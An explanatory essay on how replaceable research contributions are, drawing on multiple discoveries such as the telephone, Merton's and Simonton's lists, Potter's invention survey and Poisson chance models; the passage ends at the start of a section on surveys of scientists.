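# How replaceable research contributions are: evidence from multiple discoveries and the loss of scientists

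## What it means for a research result to be replaceable

A research result is replaceable to the extent that someone else would soon have produced it if its author had not. Replaceability matters to historians of science, funders and people choosing a research career because whoever makes a discovery gets the credit for it, but the difference they made depends on what would have happened without them. Much of the evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently, and the telephone is among the best known of these.

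On 14 February 1876, the US Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell and a caveat, a provisional notice of an invention, from the engineer Elisha Gray. According to the Library of Congress' *Who is credited as inventing the telephone?*, Bell's was the fifth entry of the day and Gray's the 39th. The historian Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, presented the episode as an instructive example of simultaneous invention, and the legal scholar Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, also counts Gray as an independent inventor. How replaceable Bell's contribution was depends on what the world would have lost without him.

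The 34 places between the two entries are a poor guide to how long the world would have waited for the telephone without Bell. Beauchamp (2010) points out in *Who Invented the Telephone?* that Gray had concentrated on his telegraph schemes and did not immediately turn his ideas about transmitting the voice into a working device. Gray or someone else would still have had to do that work, and nobody knows how long it would have taken. It is also disputed whether the two men worked independently. From 1885 Bell's opponents alleged that he or his lawyers, with illicit help inside the Patent Office, had slipped Gray's idea for a transmitter into Bell's application. Beauchamp rates the evidence of wrongdoing as anything from highly tenuous to fairly plausible. If the charge were true, the transmitter idea in Bell's application would have been copied, and would not be evidence that two people had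 reached it independently.

Whether Bell was replaceable also depends on what counts as "the telephone". Read narrowly, his patent covered one machine for turning sound into current and back, and there may have been no other candidate for inventing it. American courts read the patent as covering every way of sending speech by electricity, and under that description there were plenty of other candidates. The German scientist Philipp Reis had built a "Telephon" by 1861 that carried musical tones and, after small adjustments and with very careful handling, could carry speech. The Italian-born machinist Antonio Meucci had filed a patent caveat in 1871. Research results in general look more replaceable the more loosely they are described, so any estimate has to begin by fixing what would count as the same result.

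### The result, the output and the job

Suppose a particular chemist had never entered chemistry. We can ask whether someone else would have found the same results, whether the field would have produced as much work on any subject, and whether someone else would have filled the job. These questions can easily have different answers, though people tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to all. A university may hire another chemist who publishes just as much but on quite different problems, and the results the missing chemist would have found may then stay undiscovered for decades. Alternatively, the post may stay empty and the department may publish less, while a laboratory elsewhere reports the same result within the year.

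Career advisers usually apply the idea of replaceability to jobs. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, defines a person's replaceability as the degree to which the impact of a role would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. In 2015 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours corrected its earlier advice in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which illustrates the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's true contribution is fewer than 100 lives saved.

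The size of the reduction depends partly on who else the hospital could have hired. It might have found nobody else at the same salary. It presumably chose the best applicant, and the runner-up might have been much worse. The runner-up also does some good in another job, which should be counted. If the true contribution is half of the apparent one, it is still 50 lives. 80,000 Hours had at times suggested that direct impact is typically near zero after accounting for replacement. It apologised because it was concerned that this had discouraged people from jobs where they would have done a lot of good.

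In research, unlike in most surgery, the person who would produce a scientist's results in their absence need not be the person hired to replace them. The American sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought that other scientists would eventually have rediscovered everything a scientific genius found, but that it would have taken many of them, each contributing a part. If that is right, every one of a great scientist's results could be replaceable even though no single hire could replace the scientist.

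### Multiples and singletons

Merton also supplied the usual vocabulary. A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently, even if they make it years apart. A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team ever made.

The words "as far as anyone knows" matter in that definition, because once a result is in print, the people best able to find it for themselves are also the most likely to read about it and stop looking. Some singletons must therefore be *forestalled multiples*, discoveries that others would have made if the result had not been published first. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that appear to be singletons. This bold hypothesis is hard to refute, since for almost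 any singleton one can say that a second discoverer was on the way. It also ignores how long the second discovery would have taken. A discovery is a multiple "in principle" whether the second discoverer was two months or 60 years away, but for most practical purposes these are entirely different cases.

### How long the wait would be

The *annual rediscovery probability*, h, is the chance that someone else reaches a result in a given year if its author did not deliver it. The *counterfactual delay* is how much later the result would have arrived if its author had not produced it.

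If h is the same every year, the rest is short arithmetic. The chance that nobody finds the result in the first year is 1 − h. The chance that nobody finds it in two years is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance that it is still missing after T years is

(1 − h)^T.

For the average wait, call it W, one can reason as follows. The first year passes in any case. With probability 1 − h nobody has found the result by the end of it, and the world is back where it started, with the same average wait still ahead. So W = 1 + (1 − h)W, which rearranges to

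W = 1/h.

The figure 1/h is approximate because it counts the wait in whole years, and a result found partway through a year makes the actual wait slightly shorter.

If h = 5%, the chance that the result is still missing after 10 years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The average wait is 20 years. Half of all such results would turn up within 14 years, but about 13% would still be missing after 40, and these long waits raise the average. The table gives the same quantities for other values of h.

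| Annual rediscovery probability (h) | Still missing after 10 years | Still missing after 20 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 100 years |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 33 years |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 20 years |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 10 years |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 5 years |

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, estimates the chance that someone else would find a dropped idea within 20 years. It uses a rough figure of 2 to 3% a year for an ordinary paper and an assumed 10% for an important one. On those numbers, an ordinary idea would more likely than not still be missing after 20 years, whereas someone else would very probably have found an important one.

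Such estimates usually start from the chance that a rival publishes first while a project is under way, so they depend a good deal on the project's length. If that chance is 2 to 3% over a one-year project, h is 2 to 3%. If the same chance is spread over two years, h is about half as large, and by Clancy's reckoning 74 to 82% of abandoned ideas would still be missing after 20 years, compared with 54 to 67% for the one-year project.

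### What a delay costs

If a result was certain to come sooner or later, its author's contribution was only to make it available earlier, which can still be very valuable. Suppose a treatment saves 1,000 lives a year from the day doctors adopt it. If it is delayed by four years, 4,000 people die whom it would have saved, even if the second discoverer's treatment is identical to the first's. With h = 5%, the average delay is 20 years and the expected loss is 20,000 lives. Often another treatment would do the same job in the meantime, and the loss would then end earlier than the formula implies. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* lists speeding up progress, temporarily or even permanently, among the ways to affect the long-term future, because it gives people earlier access to prosperity and technology.

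A late result also delays the work that builds on it, though not always by the full amount. Suppose the next step in a field needs both a theorem and an instrument. If the instrument is ready and the theorem comes two years late, the next step also comes two years late, and so may the step after that. If engineers need another three years to finish the instrument, the same delay to the theorem does not delay the next step. How much a discovery speeds up its field therefore depends on whether everything else the next step needs is ready.

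Some results are useful only before a certain date. A method for predicting floods can't help a town after the flood, and people who work on AI safety worry that some methods will come too late for the systems that need them. For such results, the chance that the result is still missing when the date arrives matters more than the average wait. With T years remaining, that chance is (1 − h)^T. If h = 10% and people need the result within three years, the chance that nobody else delivers it in time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The average wait of only ten years would make the result seem safer from the loss of its author than it is.

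It is also not always clear whether a result "arrives" when it is first published or when scientists start to use it. Merton argued that a multiple does not prove all but one of its discoverers superfluous, because a discovery does not always enter science as soon as somebody makes it. Scientists have often published new ideas that nobody noticed until someone else found them again. Several independent announcements make it more likely that colleagues will hear of a result and use it, and they help confirm that it is true. So a second discoverer who does not change the date of first publication may still bring the result into use sooner.

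### Why the yearly chance is not constant

If h is constant, a result nobody has found after 30 years is as likely to be found in the next year as it was in the first, which few historians would accept. Clancy gives reasons why h might rise or fall over time. It may rise as neighbouring knowledge fills in and makes the missing result easier to see, or fall if the field moves on and nobody works near it any longer. The author's absence can also change h, because colleagues lose a source of help and outsiders lose a competitor.

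When h changes from year to year, the chance that the result is still missing is the product of the yearly chances of failure, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) and so on. Suppose h starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a year. After ten years, the chance that the result is still missing is 57%, close to the 60% under a constant 5%. After 20 years it is 10%, compared with 36%. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart with ten years of data, yet they differ greatly in how much of science would eventually have appeared without its authors.

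Results differ in h, so using their average can be misleading. Imagine a field in which half of the results have an h of 10% and the other half an h of 1%. Putting the average, 5.5%, into the formula gives a 32% chance that a typical result is still missing after 20 years. The true proportion is 47%, because most of the hard-to-find half is still missing. The average wait is 55 years, whereas 1/h with the averaged figure gives 18. After 20 years, most of the missing results are hard to find, so the average h among them has dropped to about 2%, although no single result has become harder to find. An observer who saw rediscoveries become rarer might wrongly conclude that the field had lost interest.

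How replaceable a result is depends on how many people are looking for it. Even Merton, who was confident in multiples, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians count the scientists who solved a problem but usually do not know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many researchers, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given period. If funders gave only one grant per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that had looked inevitable might no longer be, at least for a while.

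Evidence on whether a particular result would have appeared anyway comes from lists of famous multiples, surveys and archives that also count ordinary results, work that lay neglected or behind closed borders, and rediscoveries in machine learning, where AI research agents may now be raising h. Deaths and dismissals of scientists mainly provide evidence about output, meaning how much colleagues and whole fields produce after a loss. Historical records contain much less about who would have filled a given job. For that question, 80,000 Hours recommends asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you.

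## Historical lists of multiple discoveries and their selection bias

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, gives the number as 148. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, no matter who makes it, even though nobody can predict what it will be.

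By 1961 Merton had collected more cases. Later writers put his total at either 261 or 264. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Simonton reports analysing 579 multiples in a 1979 study.

The observation behind these lists is much older than 1922. Merton names Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had remarked that scientists often make the same discovery independently, so the idea of multiples is itself an example of multiple discovery. He complained that it seemed "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". People kept noticing multiples and giving examples, but hardly anyone studied them systematically.

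### Counting only the multiples

Anyone compiling a list of multiple discoveries looks for discoveries with more than one discoverer and leaves out the rest. As Clancy points out, such a list can show that independent discovery is possible, but not how common it is. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases could have come from 300 discoveries, in which case about half of all discoveries were multiples, or from 15,000, in which case 1% were.

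Dividing the number of listed multiples by a separate count of discoveries does not give a usable estimate of how common multiples are, because the multiples were not drawn from the discoveries counted. For a different study, in 1975, Simonton tabulated 12,761 major scientific contributions made between 800 BC and 1900. Ogburn and Thomas's 148 multiples equal 1.2% of that total, and Simonton's own 579 equal 4.5%. The apparent rate almost quadruples between the two lists, which could happen simply because Simonton had more cases available.

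### Who gets onto the lists

A list of multiple discoveries can include a second discoverer only if a historian has noticed them, and historians look hardest at famous results. Kuratowski's theorem, from the late 1920s, identifies exactly which networks one can draw on paper without lines crossing. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018), its American co-discoverers, Orrin Frink and Paul Smith, reduced their version to a one-line abstract. The theorem became famous and led to a priority dispute, so historians have studied its origins in detail. Had it been a minor result, probably nobody would have connected that one line with Kuratowski's paper, and the theorem would now appear to be his alone.

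Other cases may be missing because of professional etiquette. Whitty writes that mathematicians consider priority disputes to be in poor taste, and so tend to overlook simultaneous discoveries. Simonton compared the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas with the predictions of a simple chance model, and concluded that the true number of multiples might be much larger, especially of those with only a few discoverers.

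Patchy records make the lists too short and skew them towards celebrated discoveries. This makes it hard to generalise from the lists, because celebrated discoveries may have attracted far more competitors than ordinary ones.

### What counts as the same discovery

Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines a multiple as two or more people independently arriving at a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. What counts as a multiple therefore depends heavily on how similar the results have to be. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of Edison's electric light that names 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. Many of the bulbs before Edison's worked but were impractical. Edison was extremely replaceable if the invention is a wire that glows when a current runs through it, but there were far fewer candidates to replace him if it is a lamp that people would buy for their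 homes.

The conservation of energy is a more serious case, because it is not clear that several people made the same discovery. Historians have often described it as a simultaneous discovery of the nineteenth century, but the historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, saw a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the experimental and conceptual elements that scientists soon combined into the theory.

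The two descriptions have opposite implications for replaceability. If several people each discovered the whole law, science could have lost all but one of them without losing the law. If each found a different part, the loss of any one of them might have left a gap that somebody else had to fill. Listing the episode as a single multiple assumes the first description, and if the results were in fact different, it makes the discoveries look more replaceable than they were.

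Whitty suggests that mathematics allows a finer comparison, because one can ask whether two people proved the same theorem. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions, appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. The sequence is so specific that it is hard to see these as two different discoveries. But independently proved theorems do not always match. In 1954 Ford and Fulkerson reported a general theorem about the largest flow a network can carry, and Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in a 1956 thesis in Bratislava. Whether this counts as a multiple depends on whether later work needed the general theorem.

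Merton's definition also covers discoveries made many years apart. Kepler classified a family of regular tilings of the plane in 1619, and Whitty finds at least three rediscoveries, in 1887, 1905 and 1907. The last two are good evidence that if either author had not done the work, someone else soon would have. The 268-year gap after Kepler is, if anything, evidence that his work was hard to replace, but Merton's definition would still count his classification and the 1887 rediscovery as a multiple discovery.

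The lists also miss multiples when scientists fail to recognise that two results are the same. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Re-inventing Willis* traces one such result through several fields. In 1922 the statistician Yule wanted to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species while most contain few. In his model every species has the same chance of giving rise to a new one, so larger genera grow faster. Herbert Simon later used an equivalent process to explain why a few words are so common in books. In 1999 Barabási and Albert rediscovered Simon's model, and it became known as "preferential attachment". A historian searching by name or by field would find several singletons rather than one multiple.

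### Whether the discoverers were independent

An inventor who copied another's work is no evidence that the original inventor was replaceable. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, which makes it durable. But Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, notes that Hancock apparently began work on his process only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Similarly, Nicolas Appert and Peter Durand are both credited with a method of preserving food, but the process Durand patented in England seems to have been Appert's.

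Counting such pairs makes multiples look too common, but excluding every inventor who might have heard of a rival makes them look too rare. Some writers have suggested that Werner von Siemens took the idea of an electric tram from the Russian inventor Fyodor Pirotsky. According to Potter, we know only that Siemens had access to a publication that featured Pirotsky's work. He may never have read it, or may have read it and learned nothing he needed.

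Two people can also work without any contact and still both depend on a third. In 1896 two mathematicians separately proved the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out among larger and larger numbers. Whitty considers both proofs inevitable after 1859, when Bernhard Riemann set out the plan for them. If so, losing either mathematician in 1895 would have made very little difference, but losing Riemann in 1858 might have delayed both proofs. The two proofs don't show how soon someone else would have thought of Riemann's plan.

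### Merton's forestalled multiples

Any count of multiple discoveries is too low because it misses forestalled multiples, which other scientists would have discovered if someone hadn't published first. These appear in the historical record as singletons, because only one discoverer published. Merton believed that singletons in general were forestalled multiples.

Merton had to infer the existence of these rivals from how scientists behave, because the rivals never finished their work. One of his more plausible arguments, according to Brooke in the London Review of Books, is that researchers would not care so much about being first unless they thought someone else might be. Merton describes scientists who keep their early work secret and others who publish too soon to establish a claim. In a survey of eminent American scientists, rivalry ranked second only to curiosity as a motive for their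 work. Merton doubted scientists' claims of indifference to priority, and as a rule of thumb he expected any biography that made this claim about its subject to describe a priority dispute a few pages later. A memoir of the surgeon William Halsted, for example, praises his indifference to priority, but about twenty pages later it prints a letter in which he insists that he anticipated all of a colleague's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

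These stories are good evidence that scientists worry about rivals, but much weaker evidence of how many rivals they have. A chemist who has spent four years on a problem might be secretive even if the chance of losing credit for it is only 3%. The stories would be much the same whether nearly every discovery had a second discoverer close behind or only one in thirty did.

Abandoned projects are better evidence, because somebody was working on the problem. Merton mentions an American clearing house, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, which existed partly to spare researchers the distress of learning, just before they submitted a manuscript, that someone else had already done the work. A researcher with a finished manuscript would clearly have delivered the result, but one who gave up halfway might not have, since many projects fail or end up somewhere unexpected. Estimating the number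 of forestalled multiples from abandoned projects would require knowing what proportion would have succeeded, and Merton had no such figure.

### Could anything count against the hypothesis?

Merton himself called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", in a passage that Whitty quotes. Even what looks like a genuine singleton can't disprove it. Tom Fowler's 1998 doctoral dissertation, for example, proved a 1977 conjecture about colouring the edges of networks, using a technique that only a small and well-coordinated group of specialists had mastered. Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof must have been very unlikely. But a defender of Merton can reply that another member of the group would have proved the conjecture by 2010, or if not then by 2050, and no observation made today could contradict them.

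The claim that others would have found most singletons can be tested if it includes a time limit, such as within ten years of losing the original discoverer. *Progression of the Inevitable* says that convincing proof of inevitability in general would require running history more than once. The nearest substitute is a result that other scientists never learned of, since it can't have discouraged anyone from looking. If the claim is right, others should have found most of these results again within ten years, and if most took much longer, it is false.

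Merton did have a case of this sort. Many of the discoveries of the English scientist Henry Cavendish remained unknown after his death, and, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, other scientists made them again. The hypothesis predicts this, but Cavendish is not a fair sample. We can recognise the importance of his unpublished discoveries largely because other people later made them. A historian who reads a forgotten notebook may not realise that it contains a discovery if nobody has made that discovery since.

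It is also easy to find a case that goes the other way. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, the rearrangements of a set of objects. Most of the theorem was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870, but mathematicians did not notice this until later. Jordan's result is one more multiple, and so a success for Merton, under the undated hypothesis, but it is a failure under the ten-year version because the rediscovery came 99 years too late. A fair test would have to start from a set of unread results, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many of them others found and when.

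### Starting from the inventions instead

Brian Potter, who writes the engineering newsletter Construction Physics, tried to estimate how often inventions have more than one inventor. He took the inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, about 190 in all, and looked for other inventors of each. Because he chose the inventions before looking, his count included those with a single inventor, which lists of multiple discoveries leave out.

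Potter accepted three grades of multiple discovery. The weakest is an earlier description of the same idea. For example, when Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it emerged that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and he almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time. Potter counted such a description only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked.

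The middle grade requires a serious attempt to make the invention. Wilhelm Ostwald was one of several people who tried to produce ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst. He failed, while Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded, but his attempt counts because his approach was roughly right. The strongest grade requires several successes or near-successes, such as the jet engines of Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, or stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered without knowing of one another.

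Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had a parallel effort of some grade, including 72 (38%) with several successes or near-successes. Potter found nobody else working on the other 85. The rate differed little between kinds of invention, and he saw no clear change between 1800 and 1970, though successes and near-successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century. A modest trend would be hard to see because, with only about 11 inventions per decade, chance alone would often move a decade's rate by 15 percentage points.

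The grades measure different aspects of replaceability. Lilienfeld's patent is good evidence that someone other than the Bell Labs team could think of a transistor, but poor evidence that someone else would have had one working in 1948 or soon after. Ostwald's failure suggests that other chemists could think of the approach to ammonia, but also that getting it to work was hard even for a very capable one. So 38% is the better figure for how often someone else came close to delivering a working invention, though it includes near-successes that might have needed years of further work. But some of the 85 apparent singletons may have had rivals who gave up when they heard the news and left no record, so the true share could be higher or lower than 38%.

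Potter also had to make many judgement calls. He was unsure whether Elisha Gray's telephone was a serious attempt or only a description. Where historians said that two efforts were independent, he generally accepted this. His list of inventions and classifications is public, so readers who disagree about particular cases can change those classifications and redo the count.

### Why major inventions are a poor guide to ordinary work

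Potter's rates are far higher than Clancy's tentative estimate that an invention has roughly an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. Part of the gap arises because Potter set no time limit, so he counted a description from 22 years earlier the same as a rival working in the same month. He suspects, with good reason, that his choice of major inventions also explains part of the gap. Many people were looking for a way to stop steel from rusting because it was an expensive problem all over the industrial world, whereas only one person might have been thinking about an improved hinge for one manufacturer's cabinets.

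A hypothetical example shows how large the selection bias could be. Suppose a country produces 1,000 inventions, 50 of them major, and someone else independently makes 40% of the major ones and 4% of the rest. Then 20 major inventions and 38 others are multiples, for a total of 58, or about 6%. A historian who studied only the major inventions would report a rate of 40%, which is correct for that group but nearly seven times the rate for all inventions.

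Potter's list also has a survivorship problem. Clancy worried that science might miss ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people would be looking for them. Potter replies that his list includes such inventions, like electrical induction, alongside ones whose value was obvious at once, like the miner's safety lamp, and that the overall rate is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate separate rates for the two groups. It is weaker still because the list includes only inventions that people eventually noticed. An important idea from 1850 that nobody ever picked up would not be on Wikipedia's timeline, and such omissions make the period's inventions look safer from loss than they were.

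The obvious next step would be to repeat the count for minor inventions. Potter thinks this would be hard to do from histories, because hardly anyone writes about such inventions.

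## Chance models of multiple discovery

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out singletons, which were made only once, and discoveries that no one has made. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple chance model that estimates how many there are of each from the multiples alone. Simonton later tested it on the historical lists.

Suppose 100 chemists are working in a field, and each has a 1% chance of finding a certain result, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one finds it is also about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. These figures would hardly change if there were 1,000 chemists with a 0.1% chance each. When many people each have a small chance, only the average number of discoverers matters. Call this average m, so that here m = 100 × 1% = 1. The chance that exactly k people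 find the result is then

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × ... × 1. This is the Poisson distribution. For 1,000 findable results with m = 1, it gives the following numbers.

| Discoverers per result | Results | Discoverers involved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 0 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 |
| 3 | 61 | 184 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 80 |

People find 632 of the 1,000 results, and 264 of those have more than one discoverer, so 42% of the known results are multiples, while 63% of the discoverers have at least one rival. The second percentage is higher because each multiple has at least two discoverers and each singleton has only one. Similarly, if half the families in a town have one child and half have three, three quarters of the children have siblings.

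The 63% figure is more useful for judging whether a discoverer was replaceable. It is the chance that at least one other person finds the same result, which in general is 1 − e^(−m). The 42% figure is the chance that a known result, picked at random, had a second discoverer.

However, the model does not account for timing, so m = 1 could describe a field where rivals finish in the same month or one where they finish a generation apart.

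### Estimating what the lists leave out

One can fit the model using the proportions of pairs, triples and larger groups on a list. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triples divided by the number of pairs is m/3. If a list has 120 pairs and 40 triples, m must be about 1. The model then implies 240 singletons and another 240 results that nobody found. As a check, the list should also have about ten quadruples.

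In 1978 Simonton reported that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in the lists of multiple discoveries by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The fitted model implied that a large proportion of findable results go undiscovered. In a later paper he put the proportion at over a third, which corresponds to a Poisson mean, m, below about 1.1.

Merton took multiples as a sign that discoveries are inevitable, but under the Poisson model, near-inevitability would produce a very different list of multiples. For people to miss only 1% of findable results, the Poisson mean m would have to be 4.6, and quadruples would then be more common than pairs. Simonton concluded that progress in science and technology is largely indeterminate. He thought the theory that discoveries depend on great geniuses was no more tenable than social determinism. His 1979 study, which also looked at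 how the eminence of 789 scientists and inventors related to multiples and to priority, gave the most support to chance, followed by the spirit of the times.

The estimate depends on historians having found most of the pairs, which is doubtful because a discovery with only two discoverers is easier to overlook than one with five. If historians had missed half the pairs in the example above, the true ratio of triples to pairs would be 40 to 240, m would fall to 0.5, and the share of results that nobody found would rise from 37% to 61%.

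### When news stops the search

The Poisson model also assumes that one person's success does not affect anyone else's chances, so it cannot account for forestalled multiples. In 1983 the sociologists Brannigan and Wanner proposed a modified model, the negative contagious Poisson, in which each discovery makes another discovery of the same thing less likely. This explains why multiples tend to occur close together in time, because rivals have to finish before the news reaches them.

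In a Poisson distribution, the variance, a measure of how widely the numbers of discoverers are spread, equals the mean. If news of a discovery stopped rivals, there would be fewer large groups and the variance would be smaller than the mean. Simonton replied in 1986 that the variance and mean were nearly equal, so the modified model made almost the same predictions as the simple one. The little contagion he found, both in his own data and in the two older lists, went in the opposite direction, as though one discovery made others slightly more likely.

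This reply is good evidence that the simple model describes the lists about as well as its rival, but weaker evidence that hardly any researchers stop work on a problem when they hear it has been solved. If some results are much easier to find than others, they will have many discoverers while the rest have few or none. That can raise the variance even if rivals always stop after a publication, and it could roughly cancel out the reduction in variance caused by their stopping.

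Another of Simonton's 1986 papers reveals a more serious problem. He ran six computer simulations of discovery, adding complications such as news of successes, news of failures and differences in the chance of success. All six produced the same distribution of multiples by number of discoverers, but different numbers of results that nobody would find.

Suppose scientists keep looking for each result until someone finds it, and an average of 0.67 rivals also finish before the news reaches them. Among 100 multiples there would be about 70 pairs, 23 triples and five quadruples. The Poisson model with m = 1 predicts almost the same counts, with about 70 pairs, 23 triples and six quadruples. But under the Poisson model scientists never find 37% of results, while in the first case they eventually find all of them. So Simonton's argument against inevitability fails if scientists keep searching for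 as long as a result is missing, and lists of multiples alone can't show whether they do.

### Papers that displace the same reference

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the chance model on a much larger scale. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had made earlier work obsolete, using a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. Then

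D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

The index is 1 if later authors cite the paper but never the work it built on, and −1 if every author who cites one also cites the other.

Li and colleagues argue that a high index mostly means a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. For instance, Watson and Crick's double-helix model of DNA displaced an incorrect triple helix by Pauling and Corey. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2. They treated papers that had displaced the same most-cited reference as "siblings" that made the same discovery.

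The number of siblings per reference had a long tail: a few references had far more papers displacing them than a Poisson distribution predicts. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's 264 multiples, in a list of 1,434 that Simonton had spent a decade collecting, and in 880 cases from an archive of protein structures. This can be consistent with Simonton's good fit to Merton's list. A Poisson model with m = 1 predicts fewer than one multiple with six or more discoverers among Merton's 264, so a handful of such cases would contradict the model even if it predicted the numbers of pairs and triples very well.

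It is less clear that siblings report the same discovery. The method works well for Church and Turing, whose papers both displaced a 1931 paper by Gödel and, within about a year of each other, showed that there are mathematical problems no mechanical procedure can solve. But two papers can also displace a work by improving on different parts of it. One of the study's examples of a breakthrough is Nash's 1951 article on non-cooperative games, whose most-cited reference is von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. That book also covers coalitions and the theory of utility, so a disruptive paper on utility could be a sibling of Nash's article without being a substitute for it.

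In support of the method, Li and colleagues report that 62% of highly disruptive papers share a field with the reference they displace, compared with about 1.5% if fields were assigned at random. This is weak support because there were only 292 fields, some as broad as molecular biology, and papers tend to cite work from their own field. The figure also compares a paper with its reference, whereas the claim about multiples requires the siblings to resemble each other.

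Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) point out in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the index can also miss genuine multiples. If two teams publish the same breakthrough, and every later paper cites both teams and none of the older work, both papers score 1. But if one team's paper had also cited the other's, every later paper would cite both that paper and one of its references. Its score would then drop to −1, below the cut-off of 0.2. Kim and colleagues devised an alternative measure, which uses the whole citation network to compare the work a paper drew on with the work that followed it. They examined the ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most, and all ten involved either simultaneous discoveries or a single breakthrough that its authors had spread over more than one paper.

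### Whether a long tail makes breakthroughs inevitable

Li and colleagues conclude that Merton was wrong about the Poisson distribution but right that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Inevitability would not follow even if all the siblings were true multiples, because the long tail describes only how discoverers are spread among the breakthroughs that were made, not how many were missed. If anything, it suggests that many discoverers crowd onto a few problems, and the other problems may have hardly anyone who could replace a lost researcher.

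The study's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Li and colleagues argue that science would still have advanced if Franklin and Gosling's work on DNA had prevailed instead of Watson and Crick's. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they published, so the two efforts were not fully independent. Li and colleagues also accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, and replaceability depends mostly on timing.

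A discovery can have rival discoverers without being inevitable. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) argues that scientists in the same field reach the same results partly because they have learned the same theories and methods. There may be other successful lines of research that none of them has explored. Church and Turing both started from Gödel's work, and the two proofs of the prime number theorem both started from Riemann's plan.

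### When some ideas are easier to find than others

The simplest explanation for a long tail is that m varies from one result to another. Cook's theorem, a central result about which computing problems are hard, probably had a high m. Stephen Cook proved it in Toronto in 1971, and Leonid Levin found something roughly equivalent in Moscow at about the same time. Whitty adds that Jack Edmonds, who was only seventy miles from Cook, would or could have found it too. Fowler's proof about colouring networks, which used a specialist technique, probably had a very low m.

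Suppose there are 1,000 findable ideas, half with an m of 0.1 and half with an m of 3. The numbers in the table are rounded, so they don't all add up exactly.

| | Hard to find (m = 0.1) | Easy to find (m = 3) | All ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never found | 452 | 25 | 477 |
| Found once | 45 | 75 | 120 |
| Found more than once | 2 | 400 | 403 |
| Multiples as a share of found ideas | 5% | 84% | 77% |

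The overall figure of 77% describes neither group well. It is close to the figure for easy ideas because people find nearly all of those and fewer than a tenth of the hard ones. The difference is just as large for the person who finds an idea, since the chance that somebody else also finds it is 95% for an easy idea and about 10% for a hard one.

A historian who had only a list of the multiples would not know that the hard group existed. Almost every entry would be an easy idea, and the ratio of triples to pairs would give an m of about 2.9. The fitted model would predict the number of quadruples almost perfectly, but it would also imply that people miss only 5% of findable ideas, when they actually miss 48%. To detect the error, the historian would have to count the singletons, because the model predicts about 78 of them and there are 120.

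## Surveys, data archives and patent records that count all results

Lists of multiples leave out singletons, but several studies have counted both. They start with all the scientists, data deposits or patents in some group and find out how many had a rival.

### Asking scientists

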